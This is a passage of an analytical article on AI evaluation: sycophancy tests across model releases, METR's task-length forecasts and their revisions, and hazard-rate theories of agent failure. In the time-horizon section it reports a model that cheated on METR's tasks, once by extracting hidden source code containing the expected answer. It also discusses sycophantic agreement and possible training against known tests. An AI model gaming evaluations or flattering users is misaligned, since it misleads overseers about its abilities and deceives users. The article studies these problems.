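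A later release could also give way less often just because it has more knowledge. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates trials in which a model gives up an answer it has the knowledge to produce from trials in which it defers because it lacks that knowledge. The second kind made up 41–42% of all trials with the Llama model the paper tested.

Wording also made a large difference in *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), for which two people independently wrote six ways each of pressing a model to abandon an answer. On average, three small models gave way 13 to 29 percentage points less often under these wordings than under the standard script. That difference is as large as many of the differences between generations in Parikh's results.

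### Three explanations of the reversal

One explanation is that newer models have a weaker general tendency to seek approval. The pressure scenes support this explanation, but the tag study mostly does not. Such a change should also have made models less responsive to "maybe?" and to users who had settled on an option.

Another explanation is that developers trained their models against known tests of sycophancy, or against similar examples. Parikh points out that OpenAI documented a reward aimed at sycophancy after the GPT-4o episode. But that reward can't have started the trend, because GPT-4 Turbo, which predates GPT-4o, already had a tag effect of −8, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, from December 2024, had one of −28. Earlier training that no company announced could still be responsible, and leaked test questions might have a similar effect.

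The third explanation is that models learned to respond to one phrasing. The strictest version is wrong, because "correct?" works as well as "right?". A broader version, that newer models resist a confident statement followed by a request to confirm it, fits the tag results best. It doesn't explain why they resist, which could be due to targeted training or a side effect of something else. Parikh raises one possible cause, that recent models may recognise a leading question that forces a yes or no answer as a test.

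Open models can help find the cause, because some developers publish copies from each stage of training. Parikh ran the tag questions on the stages of four such models. None ended up resistant to "right?", but all agreed more often with a settled user after training than before it. In one of them, Tulu 3 8B, the effect of a settled preference rose from +2 to +20 points when the developers trained it on example answers, and only to +24 when they then trained it on preference comparisons, which are pairs of better and worse answers. In the larger OLMo model, the examples made no difference and the comparisons raised the effect from +19 to +42. Preference comparisons therefore cannot be the whole explanation, which agrees with what Sharma and colleagues found in Claude 2.

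### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful new data would come from putting the same pressure on old and new releases in many new wordings, preferably written by people outside the original study. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) has a suitable design, in which the user pushes the same answer in the same words under 13 conditions and only the introduction changes, for example to an appeal to authority or an expression of despair. If newer models have become less sycophantic in general, they should give way less under nearly all of the introductions. The improvement should be largest for wordings that resemble familiar tests if developers trained against those tests.

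Researchers would also need cases where the user is right. Parikh's decisions have no correct answer, so researchers cannot use them to tell whether a model judges claims more carefully or contradicts confident users by habit. Either change should make the model agree less often with false claims, but only a habit of contradiction should also make it agree less often with true ones.

Researchers could test the cause directly by taking two copies of an open model and training only one to resist tagged questions. If the trained copy then resisted questions tagged with "right?" but still agreed with settled and hesitant users, it would reproduce the pattern in the newer commercial models. This would show that narrow training can produce the pattern, but not that the companies used it.

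Parikh's tests that query models through a standard interface cost a median of three cents per model, so it is practical to check each new release. The wording stays fixed, so anyone can compare new results with old ones. The tag effect can also go below zero, whereas many sycophancy scales stop at zero and would score a model that contradicts its user too readily as a complete success.

But once developers have trained a model against a fixed wording, the test will show an improvement even if a paraphrase still brings out the old behaviour. Parikh therefore proposes drawing new tags and statements from a large bank for every release. If a later release resisted the original questions but not the new ones, the training would probably have changed its answers to the familiar wording without removing its tendency to agree.

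## The growth of task length: a forecast checked while its measure was revised

Parikh's results showed a direction of change, and rewording the questions could weaken it. The best-known forecast about AI models instead gives a rate. In March 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reported that the length of the tasks that leading models can complete had been doubling about every seven months. Companies have released many models since, so the forecast has been tested on models that came out after it was made. But METR has changed its tasks, software and statistics, so when a new model beats the forecast, part of the difference may come from changes in the measurement.

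### From human working time to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds, and the hardest take a working day or longer. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks. For each of these, the researchers took the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which limits the influence of a single very slow attempt. They estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts.

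Models succeed less often on longer tasks (the next section examines why). The researchers describe this decline with the same S-shaped function σ as in the scaling formulas:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The researchers fit h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes has an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task.

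The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its latest measurements, models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. The human times also come from people new to the task. On repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it.

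Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. Horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. On the fitted line, they doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

### Two later releases

If a model has a horizon of H₀, a 207-day doubling implies that a leading model released d days later will have a horizon of

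H = H₀ × 2^(d/207)

In January, METR (2026) estimated the task length for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes, with an interval of 32 to 106. Claude Opus 4.5 was released 273 days after Sonnet, so the formula forecasts 150 minutes, but METR measured 320. Opus 4.6 was released 346 days after Sonnet, which gives a forecast of 191 minutes, but METR measured 719. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours.

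This is an illustration anchored on one model, and other reasonable choices give different forecasts. All figures in the table are in minutes.

| Starting model and doubling time | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 207 days | 150 | 191 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 143 days | 225 | 321 |
| o3, 207 days | 254 | 325 |
| METR's measurement | 320 | 719 |
| 95% interval | 170–729 | 318–3,960 |

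The forecasts in the first row fall below both intervals. Starting from o3 (121 minutes, April 2025) brings them inside, though only just for Opus 4.6. Using the 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues had calculated from 2024 models also brings them inside. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in this recent trend because it rested on so few models.

Whether the forecast for Opus 4.5 holds also depends on which tasks METR used. On the original 170 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56 minutes and Opus 4.5 scored 289, with an interval of 110 to 1,268. The forecast of 140 minutes is inside that interval. On the new tasks, with the same two models and the same doubling time, the forecast falls outside the interval, mainly because the interval is narrower.

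### One trend, a faster one, or an accelerating one

METR has since published other fits, some of which already include Opus 4.5:

| Models and tasks | Doubling time (95% interval) | Includes Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 207 days (166–240) | no |
| 2019 to late 2025, original tasks | 196 days (162–223) | yes |
| 2023 to late 2025, revised tasks | 131 days (107–161) | yes |
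| 2024 to late 2025, revised tasks | 89 days | yes |

Only the first fit makes a real prediction for Opus 4.5. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that an earlier edition of the paper gave a doubling time of 212 days. Using that figure would lower the two forecasts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by at most about five minutes. The long-run figure hardly changed when METR added the later models, because a few recent points have limited influence on a line fitted to data from 2019 onward.

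Opus 4.6 can be used to test all four fits because none of them includes it. It came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, a doubling time of 207 days gives a forecast of 409 minutes, 131 days gives 471, and 89 days gives 566. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 719 minutes, which is closest to the highest forecast, but the estimate's interval contains all three.

Growth could also be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. That comparison only runs to March 2025, before the release of most of the models whose results suggest acceleration.

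An invented example shows how long such a curve can go unnoticed. Suppose two theories start from a horizon of 60 minutes that first doubles in 207 days. In one, every later doubling also takes 207 days, while in the other, each takes 10% less time than the last. After a year, the forecasts are 204 and 215 minutes, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty of any measurement so far. After three years, they are about 39 and 140 hours, and after five years, about 450 hours and more than a million hours.

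### Why more releases settle less than they seem to

New models do not provide fully independent data points, because METR tests them all on the same tasks. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If METR happens to choose long tasks that suit language models, every strong model will get a long time horizon.

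Kwa and colleagues argue that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does not change the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and also found the trend more reliable. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed doubling times by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

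The errors cancel only if they are proportionally the same for short and long tasks. If METR's times were right for short tasks but double what they should have been for the longest ones, the true horizon of Opus 4.6 might be nearer 360 minutes than 719. The doubling time implied by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 would then be 134 days instead of 97. But if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, METR would have underestimated the length of those tasks and understated the growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

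Multiplying human time by the same factor also need not raise difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used data on 26 models to estimate the relationship between human time and difficulty instead of assuming its form. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere rises nearly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was about 3.5 minutes, may come from models' horizons passing through this easier range. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that range, so this can't explain the results for the two Opus models.

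### New tasks and a corrected formula

In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, usually because a description was confusing, the scoring was faulty or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had timed only 5 of the 31. METR also moved the tests to different software, which had little effect on most scores.

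The new suite changed the apparent speed of progress. The estimated task length for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. Calculated from these two models alone, the doubling time shortened from 188 to 148 days, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models on the new suite, partly because some were no longer available. It kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the long-run trend reported for the new suite combines results from both suites. The original study had no access to GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and instead tested substitutes that OpenAI advertised as equivalent.

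Two months later, METR (2026) explained that a penalty it had used in fitting the curves had mistakenly made them too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake inflated the horizon. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figure of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 predates the correction, but even a 20% reduction would leave it at 256 minutes, well above the forecast of 150.

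The same analysis shows that the formula can give a model near the limit of the suite a lower score for better results. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR changed all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours. The curve became steeper because it no longer had to allow for those failures, and this lowered the horizon.

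METR also tried other reasonable ways to calculate the horizon of Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Same steepness for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Allowing for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, allowing for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The second method best predicted results on held-out groups of tasks. Allowing for errors in the recorded task times lowers the horizon because the longest times probably include many overestimates. The horizon is lower on private tasks mostly because Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

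Even the lowest figure in the table is well above the forecast of 191 minutes. It implies that the horizon had doubled about every 143 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 97 days by the standard method. METR found that these adjustments made little difference to most older models, so the starting point of 60 minutes should still be roughly right. Growth after early 2025 therefore looks faster than one doubling every seven months whichever analysis METR chooses, but how much faster depends on that choice. This conclusion assumes that the tasks are representative, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty.

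### Too few tasks above 16 hours

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs both tasks the model usually fails and tasks it usually completes. Weeks after introducing the larger suite, METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated. In May, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a press report that gave this model a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and says that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long.

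Leaving out unreliable measurements can also bias the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software industry, follows METR's rule of omitting models whose horizon exceeds 16 hours when it fits a trend. Because the rule removes only the highest values, it can make growth appear slower just as models reach the limit. The study's design also includes a better check, which fits the trend only to models released before coding agents transformed the industry and compares the forecast with later models.

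Scoring GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR evaluated in June 2026, caused even more uncertainty. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours (5 to 40). Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

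Each choice has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR without data on several long tasks, where it most needed data. METR did not consider any of the three results robust.

The estimates for Sol therefore do not show which curve is right. By the date of METR's report, a horizon that doubled every 207 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's would have reached about 5 hours, and one that doubled every 89 days from Opus 4.5's would have reached about 28 hours. Both forecasts roughly fit within the interval around 11.3 hours, but the interval around 71 hours includes only the faster one.

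### A forecast that the suite could not score

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, published a forecast on 14 January 2026 of the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. At the time, Opus 4.5 led with about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this to 24 because growth might have accelerated. She gave a 20% chance of a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40.

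METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours the next month, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, since the suite had few very long tasks and people had not timed most of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, was more cautious, concluding that Opus 4.6 was clearly better than earlier models but that the interval around its estimate was so wide that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

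Cotra fixed a number, a date and a range of uncertainty before the results existed, which made her forecast easy to test in principle. But her median of 24 hours was above the 16 hours that METR's suite could measure reliably. Her forecast could also look too high or too low depending on how METR scored cheating. Sol's result could be 11.3 hours, which is below her 15-hour mark, or 71 or 270 hours, which are both above her 40-hour mark. A forecaster can avoid these problems by also fixing in advance which tasks and scoring rules will count, and how to treat a result above the suite's limit.

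### Growth on other kinds of work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, contains METR's newest evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when the work required judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The longer tasks raise the maximum task length the suite can measure, but they also change the measure again, so METR would need to test older models on the new tasks as well to compare these results with the forecast of March 2025.

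Companies' records of their own work provide a different kind of test, with other tasks and investigators. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks without help. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

One can estimate a horizon for each month by placing each result at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and drawing METR's curve through that month's two results. This gives about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. These figures are only a rough guide, because the March horizon is well below the length of the shortest tasks in the data. They suggest a growth rate between METR's long-run and recent estimates, but much shorter horizons than on METR's suite.

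*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary on company data, argues that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overstate what models can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. It bases the claim of a widening gap partly on OpenAI's horizon at 80% success between June and October. The rough calculation above used a lower success rate and a longer period, so the two results need not conflict.

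The lower level is less surprising than the possible difference in growth. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those where conditions change during the work, but improved at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks. If the commentary is right, those rates are no longer similar. OpenAI's figures alone may not show this, because researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the growth.

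## Why agents fail on longer tasks: constant or falling failure rates

METR's 50% time horizon is one point on a curve that shows how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Theories about why it falls predict different shapes for the curve, so two theories can imply the same 50% horizon but different success rates at other task lengths. Those differences matter to anyone who needs a model to succeed 99% of the time, and METR has too little data to measure horizons reliably at that level. Researchers have mostly tested these theories on METR's results, and it is doubtful whether those results are enough to distinguish between the theories.

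### A half-life for AI agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate. For every minute that a task would take a human, the agent runs the same risk of failing, however much of the task it has already done. Radioactive atoms decay in this way too, so each agent has a half-life, which is its 50% horizon T. Its chance of completing a task of length t is

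S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. To find the horizon at some other success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

t = T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

If the failure rate is constant, a model with a 50% horizon of T has an 80% horizon of 0.32 T and a 99% horizon of 0.0145 T, or about T/70. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a human about four minutes or less.

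Ord suggests that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that an agent that fails any one of them fails the whole task. If so, a small improvement in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumptions and shows that the horizon, counted in steps, is ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is now the chance of getting one step right. A model that gets 99% of steps right can complete 69 steps half of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete 693.

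Ord gave three pieces of evidence for a constant hazard rate. An exponential curve matched METR's data about as well as METR's own S-shaped curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. The 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is close to the predicted 0.32. The 80% and 50% horizons also had almost the same doubling time, as they should if the hazard rate halves every seven months. This third piece of evidence is weak, because any curve that stretches over time without changing shape would give the same result.

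Ord called his results only suggestive. He had compared the curves by eye and did not know whether the pattern would hold on other tasks. He also noticed that it did not hold for people. On METR's chart, people completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. Ord calculated that a constant hazard would give a 6.25% success rate at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so his formula gives 0.4%. People completed more than 20%, so the discrepancy is larger than he thought. People may be better than agents at correcting their own mistakes, or their curve may decline slowly because it combines people of different ability, an effect that also matters for tasks.

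### A failure rate that falls

In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, the usual next step after the exponential is the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale s stretches the curve, and the shape κ determines how the hazard changes. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as for ageing machines. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls, as for newborns, whose risk of death is highest at the start. With κ at 0.6, for example, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles.

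The table compares three curves with the same 50% horizon, T.

| | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of length T/8 | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| Success on tasks of length T | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on tasks of length 8T | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |
| 99% horizon | T/69 | T/1,160 | T/93,000 |

A falling hazard is good news for tasks longer than the horizon and bad news for shorter ones.

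In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. He found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Overall hazard fell as models improved, but κ showed no clear relation to model size or accuracy. Hamilton suggests that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while models make random errors throughout.

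METR's curve fitted better for seven models and the Weibull curve for the other seven, and Hamilton did not claim that the Weibull was right. The two curves nearly coincide where success is between 20% and 80%, the range that provides most of the information. He estimated that telling them apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 tasks. He also warned that the estimates of κ rest on limited data, particularly for older models that failed almost immediately. He added that METR's longer tasks are also harder, so the data cannot separate the effects of length and difficulty.

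The post changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on 4 February 2026, he wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra adjustable number can never fit worse. But all the models attempted the same tasks. If something about those tasks lowers κ, it will do so for every model, and the consistent result across models adds little evidence.

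METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its data after Hamilton's first analysis, which allowed a small test of the theory. Ord had been quite sure that this model's κ would be closer to the human value. Hamilton's updated fit instead put it close to the values for other models, which supports his finding that κ does not change as models improve. Ord was puzzled, because the gap between the model's 50% and 80% horizons had seemed such clear evidence of a more human κ.

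### Checking the theory on Claude Opus 4.5

On METR's original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. If the hazard were constant, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 × 289, or 93 minutes. Taken at face value, the two measured horizons imply a κ of about 0.48.

These figures should not be taken at face value, though, because METR reads both horizons off a single S-shaped curve fitted to each model's results. The 80% horizon is always the 50% horizon multiplied by 4^(−1/β), where β is the curve's steepness. The 27 minutes therefore reflect how steep the fitted curve is across all the tasks, not how often the model succeeded on half-hour tasks.

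The steepness depends on how the analyst fits the curve. The fitting error that METR later corrected made its curves too shallow, which would exaggerate the gap between the horizons. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted the same kind of curve to METR's public data with different weights and exclusions. The table gives the results in minutes. The 80% horizons in the last two rows follow from Zhao's published steepness estimates.

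| Fit for Opus 4.5 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, original tasks | 289 | 27 | 93 |
| Zhao, original tasks | 132 | 33 | 42 |
| Zhao, revised tasks | 294 | 52 | 95 |

Most of the discrepancy disappears with Zhao's fit to the original tasks. This may partly answer Ord's puzzle, since the fitting method could have produced the unusual ratio between the model's horizons.

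The 50% horizon is uncertain too. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, a METR researcher wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours (METR, 2026). That uncertainty alone would not make a constant hazard fit the measured horizons, because even with the lower figure it predicts an 80% horizon of 68 minutes. But one model's pair of horizons is too uncertain to decide between the theories.

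### When tasks differ in difficulty

Hamilton's curves and Ord's both treat a two-hour task as a one-hour task followed by another hour of the same kind. But METR's one-hour and two-hour tasks are different tasks, and some are much harder for a model than others of the same length. This variation in difficulty alone can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one.

Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour for some model, and half are easy, with a half-life of nine hours. The hazard is constant within each task. On one-hour tasks, the model succeeds on 50% of the hard ones and 93% of the easy ones, an average of 71%. On two-hour tasks, it succeeds on 25% and 86%, an average of 55%. Someone who assumed that all tasks were alike would calculate that the model had a 71% chance of surviving the first hour and, having survived it, a 55/71,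 or about 78%, chance of surviving the second. This apparent improvement arises because the model fails half of the hard tasks but only 7% of the easy ones in the first hour, so 65% of the tasks that survive it are easy.

Ord had described this effect in a footnote in 2025. METR's tasks seem to differ in this way, judging by GPT-5's results on tasks of similar length. More generally, Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted a task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases. If only the length of a task mattered and attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another reanalysis from February 2026, Jonas Moss allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, which changed the 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

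Zhao proves more generally that any of METR's S-shaped curves with β no greater than 1 could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from a mixture of tasks that each have a rising hazard. In Zhao's notation, k is the shape of the hazard within a single task, and κ is the shape of the curve fitted across tasks. Mixing tasks can make κ lower than k but never higher, so a κ of 0.6 means only that k is at least 0.6. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard and let difficulty vary, and the fitted κ was 0.53, lower than most of Hamilton's values for leading models. More accurate measurements of the curve would not show which theory is right, because the theories predict the same curve.

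The difference between people and models could have the same cause. The human data may mix people of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty, and more mixing lowers κ.

### What a second attempt reveals

METR ran each model several times on each task, and Zhao uses these repeated runs to separate the theories. Let Z stand for how difficult a particular task is for its length. The chance p that one run succeeds is

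p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

If two runs are independent once we know the task, the chance that both succeed is p², which doubles the quantity in the exponent:

p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance that a single run succeeds on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. The multiplier does not depend on Z, so it is the same for easy and hard tasks, and averaging over them does not change it. If the hazard is constant, k is 1 and the multiplier is 2, so two runs both succeed on one-hour tasks exactly as often as one run succeeds on two-hour tasks. If the hazard falls within a task, failure is less likely in the second hour than in the first, so the matching single task is longer than two hours. If the hazard rises, the matching task is shorter than two hours.

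The invented mixture passes this check. Two runs both succeed 25% of the time on the hard one-hour tasks and 86% of the time on the easy ones. The average is 55%, the same as the success rate on two-hour tasks, so the multiplier is 2, which correctly indicates a constant hazard. If the one-hour tasks were all alike, with a falling hazard, both runs would succeed 71% × 71%, or 51%, of the time. Detecting the difference between 55% and 51% requires more than one run per task.

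Zhao also shows that the direction of the result doesn't depend on the Weibull formula. If the average hazard since the start of a task never rises as the task goes on, the multiplier must be at least 2 at every length. A multiplier below 2 is therefore evidence against both Ord's original theory and the falling-hazard theory that replaced it.

### Estimates from METR's data

Zhao applied the method to METR's two public data sets, which contain about 41,600 runs on the original 170 tasks and 24,000 on the revised 228. The data sets share 155 tasks, so they don't provide independent tests. For each model, Zhao fitted the kind of curve METR uses to single runs, then calculated how far to shift it to match how often both runs in a pair succeeded. To estimate the uncertainty, Zhao repeated this on 1,000 random resamples of the groups of related tasks.

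The table converts the results for the leading models into multipliers, with 95% intervals in brackets. It uses only pairs of runs that METR started at least an hour apart. A dash means Zhao gives no such estimate.

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.30 (1.15–1.70) | – |
| o3 | 1.31 (1.13–1.70) | 1.38 (1.16–1.84) |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 (1.09–1.45) | 1.36 (1.17–1.76) |
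| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 (1.02–1.52) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 (1.12–1.73) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 1.59 (1.29–2.28) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 1.43 (1.21–1.95) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 1.48 (1.21–2.07) |

All five intervals for the original tasks lie below 2, as do three of the five for the revised tasks. No interval lies entirely above 2 for any model or version of the analysis that Zhao counts as formal evidence. The data therefore show no sign of a falling hazard, and they suggest a rising one for several leading models.

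Zhao cites a closely related result from the same data. Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría had found that the horizon at which four runs all succeed is on average about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for a single run. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

### How far to trust the estimates

The result for the revised tasks is less certain when Zhao separates them by how METR obtained the human times. With only the tasks that people had timed, none of the ten leading models had an interval entirely below 2. This is partly because smaller samples give wider intervals, but the median multiplier was also higher. It was 1.58 for all the tasks, 1.72 for the timed ones and 1.97 for those with estimated times, although the last figure covers fewer models. Zhao has not established why both groups give higher values than the full set. The result therefore depends on how well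 METR knows the lengths of its tasks.

Zhao also has to assume that runs of the same task are independent. If a server fault spoils every run in a batch, the runs will agree for a reason unrelated to the task, and the hazard will wrongly seem to rise. The table therefore uses pairs of runs started at different times, but this doesn't remove errors that recur from one batch to the next. Residual correlation would have to be between 0.57 and 0.77 to cancel the result for the five models on the original tasks. The data cannot rule out a correlation that large, because Zhao's estimate of the extra correlation within batches is 0.17, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.82.

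The estimate also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length and that METR's smooth S-shaped curve is right. That curve is hard to reconcile with Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Zhao tried a curve that does not assume this shape, but the intervals were too wide to be informative.

Even if all of this is true, the hazard may not rise during a task. No task in METR's data appears at two lengths, so Zhao has to treat a one-hour task as if it were the first hour of a longer one. But the eight-hour tasks may contain harder problems from the start. The multiplier would then be below 2 because difficulty grows faster than human working time, not because agents deteriorate as they work. Zhao accepts that METR's data fit both explanations.

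The proof is more reliable than the estimates because anyone can check its central step by hand. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, and reports having personally checked the proofs and results. The code is public.

### Making the same task longer

Experiments that vary the length of one kind of task avoid having to compare different tasks. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

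The researchers scored each addition separately, even if the total was already wrong, and found that accuracy fell as the run went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models still showed this effect, but versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

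This shows that one error makes the next more likely, which is slightly different from a rising hazard. The hazard is the chance of a first failure, so it depends on accuracy after a history with no mistakes. With such a history, the smaller models still became less accurate, but the largest stayed almost perfect for 100 turns, so their hazard was low and roughly flat. They did become unreliable once they had made a mistake. That unreliability may matter a great deal to the success rate when a model can recover from errors, as in much software work, but it makes no difference when a single error is fatal.

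In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine mostly small or older models on four kinds of artificial task at several lengths. A constant chance of failure per step fit best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. But the only alternatives were a straight line and a sudden threshold, so the study did not test whether the chance of failure gently rises or falls. Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising chance of failure. However, the agents rarely recovered from an error, so the later steps include many runs that had already failed, and accuracy would fall even if the chance of failure were constant.

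One of Mittal's tasks gives clearer evidence. The agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to reveal each one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of chains with 8 links, so a constant hazard predicts 76% for 16 links, but it succeeded on only 13%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% to zero, while a constant hazard predicts 45%. Each rate probably comes from about 15 attempts, since the published rates are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, but drops this large are unlikely to be chance. Part of the decline may come from formatting, because 21% of runs across Mittal's tasks included a reply that the program could not interpret as a valid action, and such replies became more common in longer runs.

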